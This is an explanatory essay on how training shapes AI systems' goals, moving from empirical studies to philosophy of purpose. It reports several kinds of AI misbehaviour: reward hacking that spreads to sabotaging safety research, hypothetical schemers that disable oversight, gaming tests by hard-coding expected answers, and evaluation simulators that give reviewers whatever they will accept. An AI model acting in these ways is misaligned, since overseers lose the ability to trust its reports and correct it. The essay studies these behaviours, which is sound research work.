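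They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,266 questions. The test had 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. Two of the models did as follows, with another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judging the reasoning:

| Model | Position of correct answer in training | Accuracy | Chose A | Sound reasoning, wrong option |
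|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Random | 67% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Always A | 26% | 99% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 82% | 26% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Always A | 31% | 94% | 29% |

The last column shows that these models often worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. The accuracy scores alone don't show this, because a model that always chooses A should get about a quarter of the questions right whether or not it can still do the mathematics. In one case, a model explicitly rejected option A in its reasoning just before selecting it. The reward depended only on the format of the response and the chosen letter, so it didn't directly encourage the models to choose the answer they had worked out.

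It is harder to say how common this was. The judge found it in 66% of the biased Qwen2.5 3B's responses, but a stricter check for the correct number at the end of the reasoning found it in 19%. For models trained with random positions, the stricter check found it in at most about 6% of responses, and usually far fewer.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the biased Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after training with random positions. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action in 84% of samples when that was option A, but never when it was option B. It had apparently learned to prefer the position and had no preference for harm, though someone who saw only the version with the harmful action as option A could easily have concluded that it preferred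 harm.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with the correct answers in random positions. The Qwen2.5 3B model almost entirely stopped contradicting its own reasoning. The 1.5B model improved less, and in two of its three training runs it still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions, much as the maze agents kept their early goals. A developer who checked only the mathematics questions might wrongly think that further training had removed the habit.

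The larger Qwen2.5 models didn't learn the shortcut. They kept their high accuracy and chose A no more often than they should have. Llama 3.1 8B did learn it, despite being larger than some of the models that didn't, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. All of these models are small by current standards, and the general-knowledge test was very short. But the experiment shows that one model can learn to solve problems and another to choose A when both are trained with the same correct reward.

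### Three motives for the same behaviour

A researcher can easily test whether a model is following the letter A by moving the correct answer to another letter. Testing is much harder when the possible goals concern training itself. For instance, a model that pursues a high reward might behave well in any test it treats as part of training.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen approaches this by asking which motives would lead a system to act in ways that cause training to keep those motives. One example is a coding model whose reward depends on how many tests its program passes and on a score from a reward model. Mallen describes three kinds of motive that would do well:

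| Motive | Why training keeps it | Likely behaviour in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or selection itself | A high reward is what the system is after | It looks for ways to score well, including new ones |
| Seeking long-term power | A high reward keeps the system in use, which helps it reach some later goal | It tries to gain influence, for example by disabling oversight |
| A patchwork of proxies | The system aims at several things that usually led to reward | It goes on pursuing those things, but is unlikely to carry out an ambitious new plan |

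Mallen calls these kinds of systems *fitness-seekers*, *schemers* and *kludges*. All three would write the expected answers into a program if that would pass the tests. An evaluator who catches a model doing this therefore learns little about why it cheated, though the reason strongly affects what the model does later. A fitness-seeker that becomes more capable may find more creative ways to get a high score, such as manipulating the people who assign it. A kludge might only repeat tricks it learned in training. People are kludges in this sense, if Tooby and Cosmides are right about proximate drives.

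Mallen acknowledges that this approach leaves things out. The most important omission is that a system might change its motives by reflecting on them, which he thinks could matter more than selection. The approach also ignores many of the specific ways a motive could arise. Motives might keep changing after training if systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another, much as culture changes what people want. The claim that all three behave identically in training also assumes that there is a single best way to behave there and that the system is capable enough to find it.

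People also disagree about how likely schemers are. Almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to get through training, whereas only a few goals are about reward or selection, so in that sense there are vastly more possible schemers than possible fitness-seekers. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objected that such a count proves nothing unless it accounts for which goals a neural network is likely to learn. The objection seems right. In the position experiment, one could list countless rules that fit the training data, such as choosing A except on questions about bananas, but we can't infer from their number how often a network learns one. We would need to know how likely each goal was at the start and how training affects goals that earn the same reward.

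### How training breaks ties

Training can change the relative proportions of policies that earn equal reward, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show with a simple model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a language model as a mixture of ready-made policies, where policy $i$ has probability $w_i$ of producing the response and earns an average reward of $r_i$. Training changes only the probabilities.

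Each probability depends on an underlying score $\eta_i$, with $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. If training follows the gradient of the average reward $\bar{R}$, each score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R}).$$

Policies that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear. But the rate at which a policy gains also depends on $w_i$, how often the model already uses it, because a policy used more often gets more training. So if two policies both earn the highest reward, the more common one gains faster.

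Suppose that two policies always succeed and a third always fails. Before training, the model uses the first 40% of the time, the second 20% and the third 40%. By the time training has reduced the third to 2%, the first has risen to 84% and the second has fallen to 14%. The first policy has gone from twice as common as the second to six times as common, though both earned the same reward. A small advantage before training can therefore determine which goal a system ends up with.

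Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated policy selection in a real model, Google's Gemma 3 1B. They first taught it to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refused those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob did the opposite. The questions were the same apart from the label. Afterwards, the model answered as each character about half the time.

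Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded the model for correct answers on questions with label A only. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, though it could still answer the label B questions correctly when they were given label A. When they trained the model on label B instead, it answered as Bob.

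In this experiment, more training on one set of questions made the model useless on another, without taking away any of its knowledge. But Barzdukas and colleagues had planted the two characters themselves and had each give its name, which made them easy to recognise. They don't expect failures in ordinary training to look much like this. The experiment shows what can happen if a model already contains several distinct policies, which raises the question of where those policies would come from.

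### Characters learned before the reward

To continue a story well, a language model has to predict what each character would say, given what that character knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the behaviour of AI assistants comes mostly from this ability. In their view, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

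Marks and colleagues offer a rival to Mallen's approach. Mallen asks which motives would cause themselves to be selected. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would have given the rewarded response, and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character. If a model is rewarded for cheating on a test, Mallen's approach implies only that any of three kinds of motive would fit the reward, while Marks and colleagues predict that the model will become more like a cheat in other respects too.

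Marks and colleagues cite several experiments that fit this prediction. A model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Another model learned to use archaic names for birds, and then stated that the United States has 38 states. Neither behavior has an obvious connection to the training task, but a person who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs may well be malicious, and a person who uses those bird names may well be living in the nineteenth century.

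Measurements inside a model give more direct support. In 2025, researchers studying the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o found an internal feature that became more active in the models that had turned malicious. Strengthening the feature made the models behave worse, and suppressing it made them behave better. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the model had apparently learned to represent such characters before it was trained on insecure code.

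Some of the characters may come from science fiction. In one test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. It is hard to see how any reward in its training could have taught it that goal.

The position experiment is harder for this view to explain. A character who works out that the answer is C, says so, and then chooses A is not a familiar type. Marks and colleagues discuss similar cases, such as a model that confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 and then began its answer by denying it. They suggest that the model is trying to portray a sensible character and failing, as an actor might with contradictory directions. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any out-of-character behaviour can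 then count as a failed portrayal.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only when that is useful. At the other, it has no aims and works like a simulator, so any goals belong to the Assistant. Only in the second case would a developer who gave the Assistant good intentions have no other source of goals to worry about.

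The two approaches may also be compatible. Learning from text could give some motives an initial advantage, which reward could then increase, as in the mixture model. Even a schemer's motives might first be learned from a fictional character.

### The same act, described differently

If training teaches a model what kind of character it is, how an act is described should matter as well as the act itself. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The children learn different lessons from the praise, even though they may do much the same things.

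Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this idea on reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage AI safety research.

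They then repeated the training with a short instruction that described the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, and did so on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour in the other tests was 75% to 90% lower. Researchers call this method *inoculation prompting*. Similarly, a model can train on the same examples of insecure code without becoming malicious in general if the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code.

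The rewarded actions were essentially the same in both versions, so the actions and rewards alone can't explain the difference. The persona selection model explains it easily, since a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions. Mallen's approach is also consistent with the result, because permission changes which motives would lead a model to cheat. But it predicts less clearly that a model that cheats without permission would also start to sabotage.

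An obvious limitation of the method is that the model still cheats. The broader misbehaviour may not have gone away completely either. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies can hide such misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. A developer who finds no misbehaviour in ordinary tests may therefore need to test the model with prompts that resemble those used in training.

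### Honest answers and predicted verdicts

Developers would have less need to guess at a system's goals if they could ask it questions and rely on the answers. But the system would have to be honest, and a reward may fail to single out honesty too. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

Friedl and colleagues call a system *honest* if it gives the answer that is most probable according to its own beliefs, and *truthful* if its answer is true. A football referee who trusts a usually reliable linesman may honestly make a wrong call. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness are equivalent for a system that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer.

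Developers can't usually observe a system's beliefs, but they can reward it for answers that they judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues compare an honest system with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer it expects the evaluator to accept. In one of their examples, a system is trained to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer labels every training example correctly. The honest system and the simulator give the same answers in training and earn the same reward. When they later receive code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest system reports the fault, but the simulator says that the code is fine. A city system that aims at whatever the questioner will accept is an evaluation simulator.

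The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The reward in training depends on the evaluator's best guess about the right answer.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training.
- The evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that perform perfectly in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

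The method may therefore produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares two rewards. The first, $U$, is 1 if the system gives the answer most likely to be true given its information. The second, $\tilde{U}$, is 1 if the system's answer matches the evaluator's. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same policies are best for both rewards there. A system that always does what is best for $\tilde{U}$ therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent method might produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, it repeats the evaluator's mistake.

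If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, a system that gets the highest possible reward must repeat those mistakes, so it *has* to be a simulator. Random mistakes do less harm, because a system can't predict them and may still do best by giving its honest opinion.

The theorem shows that a certain kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but not that such training usually produces a simulator. It also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which is that the method could produce any system that does perfectly in training. If we also assume that one of those systems is a simulator, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The proof adds a precise account of when an honest system and a simulator are impossible to tell apart in training.

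Real training methods favour some policies over others, even when several fit the reward. The maze agents tended to learn some features more readily than others, and in the mixture model the policy that started ahead increased its lead. Developers could in principle use such a bias to favour honesty. If honest characters are common in the training text, and the model already tends to portray the Assistant as one of them, training might strengthen that tendency. But the bias could also favour the simulator, since a model trained on a great deal of human writing may easily predict what people will believe. Nobody has shown which tendency is stronger, and developers would need to know this to get round the theorem.

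Developers could also improve the evaluator. Better instruments can let it check answers that were previously out of reach, as when Johann Galle used a telescope in 1846 to find Neptune, whose position astronomers had worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Developers can use every extra question that the evaluator can judge correctly, and that the simulator would have got wrong, to separate the two in training. However, Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about, and the most useful questions are likely to be those that people can't check.

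A third possibility is to base the feedback on what happens inside the system as well as on its answers. An honest system and a simulator may give identical answers in training, but the simulator has to work out what the evaluator thinks. If researchers could detect that step reliably, they could penalise it. Friedl and colleagues mention this kind of feedback only as future work. A detector, like Arcuschin and colleagues' probe, might pick up information that the system doesn't use. Training against it might also teach the system to avoid detection while still predicting the evaluator.

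Even then, the system and its developers would have to interpret questions the same way. Friedl and colleagues assume that they do, and that every question asks for the value of something both can represent. This is reasonable for a question about a city's population. But a more capable system might describe the world in terms that have no human equivalent, and it is unclear what an honest answer to a human question would then be.

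## What makes something the goal of a system?

Researchers who ask which goal a maze agent or a language model has learned usually assume that it has one. Suppose someone gives the city system the populations of Geneva and Chongqing, and it still names Geneva. It might have the goal of naming the more famous city, it might be trying and failing to name the larger one, or it might have no goal, only a habit. The right description depends on what it means to have a goal, and philosophers and engineers have given at least five accounts of that.

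### Reaching the same outcome despite obstacles

In James's example, Juliet was Romeo's goal because he would have got to her whatever stood in the way. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) applied much the same idea to machines. It calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. A clock is not, although its maker had a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A gun isn't purposeful either, because it can be fired at random.

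The torpedo stays on course by *negative feedback*, in which signals from the target correct the torpedo's error. If the correction is badly adjusted, the torpedo may swing further to each side until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a very similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This is a good argument for their approach, because a description that mentions neither minds nor future causes led them to a hypothesis about people as well as machines.

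They were less clear about whether a purpose requires feedback. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need it, but they also classify some purposeful behaviour as having none, such as when a frog strikes at a fly so quickly that its eyes can't guide the movement. The city system resembles the frog because it gives a single answer and receives no signal while doing so. An observer therefore has to ask it many questions to see what it persists in.

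*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes how the philosopher Ernest Nagel later developed the approach. Nagel required that a system be able to reach its goal from various starting points and by various paths, and that it compensate for disturbances. The human body meets both conditions when it keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. But a marble in a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, so Nagel had to add a further, rather obscure condition to exclude it.

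A goal is harder to define when the system fails to reach it. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. It never arrives, and a stream that no longer exists can't send it any signals. Okasha also argues that a system's behaviour usually fits several possible goals.

An obvious remedy is to consider what the system *would* do in other circumstances. Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, suggests roughly that an animal has eating as its goal if, whenever it physically can do something that would soon lead to its eating, it does it. Taken alone, this rule is too demanding. A hungry rat that turns right when the food is on the left breaks the rule, though it was surely looking for food. The rule therefore has to allow for what the rat believes, and Bennett does intend it as the basis for a theory of belief and desire. Tugby, in *The property of goal-directedness*,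 finds it difficult to state any condition of this kind that isn't circular, trivial or open to counterexamples.

### The effect that selection favoured

The salmon's failure is easier to explain from its ancestry. Salmon now return to their streams because earlier salmon that did so found somewhere to breed. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in the 1970s that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump. Ruth Millikan based a theory of this kind on the history of selection, and used it to explain what signals and thoughts are about. A major advantage of her theory is that it provides a standard for failure. A heart that can't pump is failing because pumping is still its function.

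The usual test case is a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most of these things were flies or other food. If an experimenter throws a small lead pellet past the frog, it snaps at the pellet and swallows it. The frog may have been aiming at food and made a mistake, or it may have been aiming at a small dark moving thing and got one. Philosophers have argued for at least three answers:

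- Millikan holds that the frog was after food, because snapping helped its ancestors only when they swallowed something nourishing.
- Karen Neander held that the frog's visual system correctly detected a small dark moving thing, since that is what it evolved to respond to. On her view, the pellet was bad luck for the frog's stomach but not an error of its eyes.
- Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't decide the question. As long as the small dark things were flies, a frog that aimed at either would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring.

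Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* answers part of Fodor's objection. If a child's toy sorts balls through a sieve and the smallest balls happen to be green, the sieve selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because colour doesn't affect which balls fall through. Similarly, a fly's darkness did nothing to nourish the frog that ate it.

This favours food over darkness, but leaves other candidates. The frog catches a fly, digests it, gains energy and breeds. Okasha points out that if a later step in such a chain gives an advantage, the earlier steps that lead to it do too, so choosing one step as *the* function is partly a matter of convention.

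A behavior's goal may differ from its function even when the function is clear, as Wright argued. He described plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with lamps can show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, so Wright took this to be their goal. He thought the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen varies with sunlight. According to Okasha, the real benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators. The goal and the function still differ, because the plankton follow the light under a lamp whether or not this benefits them.

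In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that what starts and stops a goal-directed action is a *marker* for the goal, not the goal itself. For instance, people stop eating when they feel full, long before the food has nourished them. If the city system uses fame as a clue to size, fame is a marker, and its mistake about Geneva is the kind that markers cause.

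A theory based on history also has odd consequences for things that have no history. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and assembled an exact copy of him. The copy would walk to his house and seem to start work on an article, but selection has never favoured anything it does. Millikan accepts that the copy would have no purposes. People who find this hard to believe need another standard of failure, and Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for one in how an organism's present goals and ways of acting depend on one another. They apply this to infants who have found a toy several times in one place and keep reaching there after watching someone hide it elsewhere. They explain the error as a lack of coordination among the infant's own goals and habits, without referring to its ancestors.

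### Whatever goal best predicts behaviour

The easiest way to predict a good chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win and work out its best move. Predicting the move from the program's code or circuits would take far longer. Daniel Dennett called the first approach the *intentional stance*, in which an interpreter treats something as a rational agent and works out what it should do, given its beliefs and goals. In Dennett's view, if this approach reliably predicts what the thing does, there is no further question about whether it really has the goal.

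This gives researchers a practical way to study animals, because each goal they attribute to an animal leads to predictions they can test. But a goal can predict behaviour well and still give a false picture of what produces it. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which can go round an obstacle to reach prey even when they lose sight of it on the way. Experiments show that a spider follows a simple rule, choosing its direction at each moment by whether it can see horizontal lines, though it seems to study the scene and plan a route before it sets out. An interpreter who credited it with a plan would still correctly predict many of its routes.

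Dennett could reply that a misleading arrangement of lines would expose the mistake. That seems right for the spider, but no experiment can distinguish the lover of chocolate from the self-defeating hater of chocolate, because they behave identically in every environment. Dennett's interpreter would say the agent loves chocolate, because the intentional stance assumes that agents are rational. Because this assumption comes from the interpreter, critics suspect that the goal does too.

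Okasha asks whether the goals that biologists attribute to living things are real or projected onto them. Biologists and philosophers have described very different processes as goal-directed, including a tadpole turning into a frog, a salmon finding its stream and a person writing an article. Understanding how one works doesn't help us understand the others. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Okasha therefore thinks the only thing these processes have in common may be that they remind us of somebody trying to do something. He argues that goal-directedness is a real property only if the processes share some internal mechanism.

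He is more favourable to biologists who write as if an organism were trying to maximise its fitness. Okasha regards this as a metaphor, but a useful one, because most of an organism's traits do serve that single end. It fails where they don't:

- An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. A sheep is then more likely to eat it, which the parasite needs in order to complete its life cycle.
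- In one species of fruit fly, some males carry an X chromosome that destroys sperm bearing a Y. The males produce far fewer sperm, but the chromosome spreads.

A biologist who asked what this ant or this fly was trying to achieve would be misled. Where the metaphor of trying does work, it therefore describes a real feature of the organism. Its traits work together, which Okasha calls *unity of purpose*, and this is true of the organism even though the interpreter supplies the language of wanting.

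### A goal represented inside the system

Okasha's best candidate for a shared mechanism is an inner state that represents the end. A system can, for example, compare this state with the current situation and act to reduce the difference. The representation exists before the action, so the future doesn't cause the action. The end doesn't have to exist either, since a salmon can represent a stream that is no longer there. The idea also covers people who don't persist. Someone who decides to learn the piano and gives up after one lesson had a goal, even though an observer could not have identified it from what they achieved in the face of obstacles.

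Okasha describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed for testing whether animals have such states. To test the first, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then conditions it to value that food less. If the rat presses less, it had been pressing to get the food, but if it presses as before, it is acting from habit. The second criterion is that the animal must be able to learn that the link between action and food has changed, for example if the food now depends on a different action.

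Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha considers the second too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to reason about what would happen if it acted differently. He also doubts that any test of behaviour will be conclusive, since the link between behaviour and inner states is so indirect.

Researchers can examine a machine's inner states, but they still have to decide what those states represent. Suppose the city system computes a number for each city and names the city with the higher number. In every training pair, the number is higher for the city that is both larger and more famous, so calling it an estimate of size rather than fame assumes the answer to the question. To settle what an inner state represents, philosophers often appeal to what it evolved or learned to track, or to what it responds to in a range of circumstances.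 The representation account therefore seems to depend on one of the other accounts.

A system can represent the right thing without pursuing it. Mishra and colleagues trained models on questions whose answer was always A, and the models sometimes worked out the correct number but chose A anyway. A system can also do a task without representing it in any obvious way. Albantakis's animats, for example, caught every small block with very simple brains. So a researcher has to find a representation and also show that it guides the system's choices.

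### The reward itself

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes down a reward, which might seem to settle what the system's goal is. One can read Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising expected reward, as a claim about what rewards can express or about what a trained system seeks.

As a claim about expression, it has known limits besides tasks like the one with the two coloured buttons. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports a result by Michael Bowling and colleagues, who interpret a goal as a set of preferences among outcomes. A Markov reward can capture those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced, and the fifth concerns time.

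The first axiom, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two outcomes or to be indifferent between them. But somebody may have no such ranking of happiness against justice, or of a walk on the beach against breakfast. Another axiom, independence, conflicts with a common attitude to risk that the economist Maurice Allais described. Suppose that a person makes two choices:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
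|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take option 1 in the first choice and option 2 in the second. Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the rewards for getting nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The first preference requires

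$$u_1 > 0.89\,u_1 + 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0.$$

The second requires

$$0.10\,u_5 + 0.90\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1 + 0.89\,u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.10\,u_5 + 0.01\,u_0 > 0.11\,u_1.$$

The two choices contradict each other, so no rewards for the three amounts can produce both. These people do seem to have a goal, which is to avoid losing a fortune they were certain to get, though a defender of the reward hypothesis can say they are being irrational.

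David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is enough" (2021), arguing that pursuing reward could be enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. In an example quoted in Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022), a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness needs perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to find them, and even language to predict future mess from a conversation. A single reward is an attractive explanation because very different abilities can all serve it.

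Glukhov objects that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. A person has to supply constraints to prevent this. Silver and colleagues could answer that a better reward would include those constraints. But Glukhov sees a similar problem in using reward to explain what people do. The typical innovator can expect little or no reward, since most of the benefit goes to other people. One can add a sense of calling to the innovator's reward, but with enough such additions one can make a reward fit any career, so the reward account is hard to refute as a description of behaviour.

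The claim about what trained systems seek is easier to test. Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, as quoted by Abel and colleagues, describes a reinforcement learning agent as always trying to increase the reward it receives. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that this is generally false. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends." The reward strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was already having such thoughts.

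Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers that it could press the button itself, its training has given it no reason to do so. Selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always goes with the reward, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. Turner adds that evolution selected for fitness without producing people who seek it.

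Vladimir Mikulik had earlier drawn a similar distinction between *reward* and what he loosely called *utility*, the objective a system itself pursues. As Turner summarises it, reward optimises a trained agent, but the agent isn't necessarily optimising for that reward. Similarly, the makers of a bottle cap may have optimised it thoroughly for keeping a bottle closed, but the cap doesn't pursue anything. In ordinary training, the reward goes to the program that adjusts the network, and the network doesn't receive it as an input when choosing an action.

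These arguments show that a system needn't seek its reward, but they don't show that it won't. Turner limits them to methods that adjust a policy directly, and accepts that training could strengthen thoughts about reward in a system that already has them. Language models may well be in that position, since they learn from text about rewards and training before they receive any reward. Turner mentions such models but doesn't analyse them.

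A system can also learn from reward without having reward as its goal. De Font Reaulx proposes, in a set of slides, that an agent treats its rewards as observations that help it learn what is valuable. Someone who wants a doughnut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. They have learned something about the doughnut without receiving a new reward.

### Is the city system's goal size, fame or reward?

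Suppose the city system was rewarded for matching a population table and can also understand written information. Its designer asks it about Geneva and Chongqing twice, giving it both populations each time. The first time, the table is correct. The second time, she tells the system that someone has swapped the two entries by mistake, so "Geneva" will earn the reward.

| What the system aims at | Table correct | Entries swapped |
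|---|---|---|
| The larger city | Chongqing | Chongqing |
| The more famous city | Geneva | Geneva |
| The reward | Chongqing | Geneva |

The second question follows Turner's definition of a *reward optimizer*, a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The designer would repeat the test with many pairs of cities, since the system might have a habit specific to Geneva. The system must also believe what she tells it. The test would not show whether a system wants the reward for its own sake or for some later purpose.

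The five accounts lead to different conclusions from the same answers:

| Account | Chongqing both times | Geneva both times | Chongqing, then Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reached despite obstacles | Larger city | More famous city | Reward |
| Effect that selection favoured | Larger city, or a match with the table | Larger city, or a match with the table | Larger city, or a match with the table |
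| Best prediction | Larger city | More famous city | Reward |
| Inner representation | Depends on what guides the choice | Depends on what guides the choice | Depends on what guides the choice |
| Reward | Reward, missed the second time | Reward, missed the first time | Reward |

On the selection account, the system's goal is the same in every column, because the answers come after training and can't change its history. The scoring program looked up populations, so fame made no difference to the reward, just as colour made no difference to the sieve. So a system that names Geneva both times is trying to name the larger city and failing, however consistently it does so. But the history doesn't determine whether the goal is to name the larger city or to match the table, because both were steps toward the reward, like the frog's catching a fly and digesting it.

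Checking that verdict would require reading the scoring program. Suppose the program had counted newspaper articles instead of people, and the larger city in every training pair also appeared in more articles. Every reward would have been the same, so with the same starting weights and order of examples, training would have produced exactly the same network. By the selection account, the two networks have different goals, although no experiment on the networks themselves could tell them apart. A supporter can accept this, since of two identical pieces of metal, one can be a paperweight and the other a doorstop. But then knowing the goal doesn't help predict what either network will do.

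On the representation account, identifying a system's goal requires looking inside it. Suppose the system names Geneva both times. It may have no estimate of size, or it may have one that the figures in the prompt fail to change. A researcher could find the number that seems to decide its answers, raise it for Chongqing and see whether the answer changes. If it does, she could vary the cities' populations and fame separately to see which changes the number. If the number follows fame even when the system has good evidence about population, that would be a reason to call its goal fame. If no such number guides the choice and the system has only memorised which name to give for each pair, it might have no goal on this account, though it would still have one on the other four.

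Assuming that a system has a goal can help predict its behavior even if the system doesn't represent that goal. Imagine an enormous list that gives the larger of any two cities, whether or not the question includes their populations. An interpreter could predict its answers perfectly by assuming that its goal is to name the larger city. Dennett's approach seems to allow the list to have that goal, whereas someone who requires an inner representation would say that only the people who compiled the list had it.

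### Do the accounts compete?

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "goal" for several different questions. The history of selection explains why a trait or a policy exists, while an inner representation explains how the system produces its behaviour now. Biologists call these *ultimate* and *proximate* explanations, and Okasha warns against confusing them. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which helps the queen's offspring survive instead. This may explain why the habit evolved, but a bee's nervous system is probably too simple for it to want that outcome. Someone who wants to know what a system will do next can often rely on persistence or prediction without settling either of the other questions.

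The selection account is the least helpful for learned goals. It lets us say that the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed to get it, but gives us no obvious way to say that the agent was competently pursuing something else. It is more useful for identifying what went wrong, since persistence and prediction alone give no reason to call the agent's behaviour a mistake.

Separating the questions leaves two disagreements. Dennett and his critics disagree about whether having a goal is anything more than behaving in a way that can be predicted from that goal. This difference is philosophical, because both sides can agree about everything the enormous list does and still disagree about whether it has a goal. Turner's dispute with the textbook is about how trained systems behave. The answer could vary between systems, and experiments such as the one with the swapped table could settle it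 for each one.

People can also reject the goals that evolution or their families gave them. Suppose a man's parents brought him up to marry and take over the family farm, but he enters a monastery instead. If we judge by what he keeps doing despite loneliness and his family's pleas, his goal is the religious life. An interpreter would agree as long as his vows predict what he does. If he often broke them, it might be impossible to say what he was trying to achieve, because we can treat something as an agent only if its aims are coherent enough, as Okasha says of both people and organisms. On the representation account, he can have both goals at once, a vow and a conflicting desire, and the question is which of them guides his actions.

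By the selection account, his sexual desire has the function of producing children whatever he decides. But Okasha points out that functions belong to traits, whereas goals belong to the whole organism, so he isn't failing at a goal of his own when he ignores that function. A defender of the reward account could say that he must find the monastery more rewarding, but without an independent measure of reward, the only evidence for this is that he went there. Turner's more informative view is that past rewards helped shape what he cares about, and he may now avoid a pleasure because it would change what he cares about, as people avoid addictive drugs. His parents might still argue that he *ought* to want what evolution or his upbringing prepared him for, but they would need a further premise about what makes a goal worth having, because all five accounts concern which goals he has.
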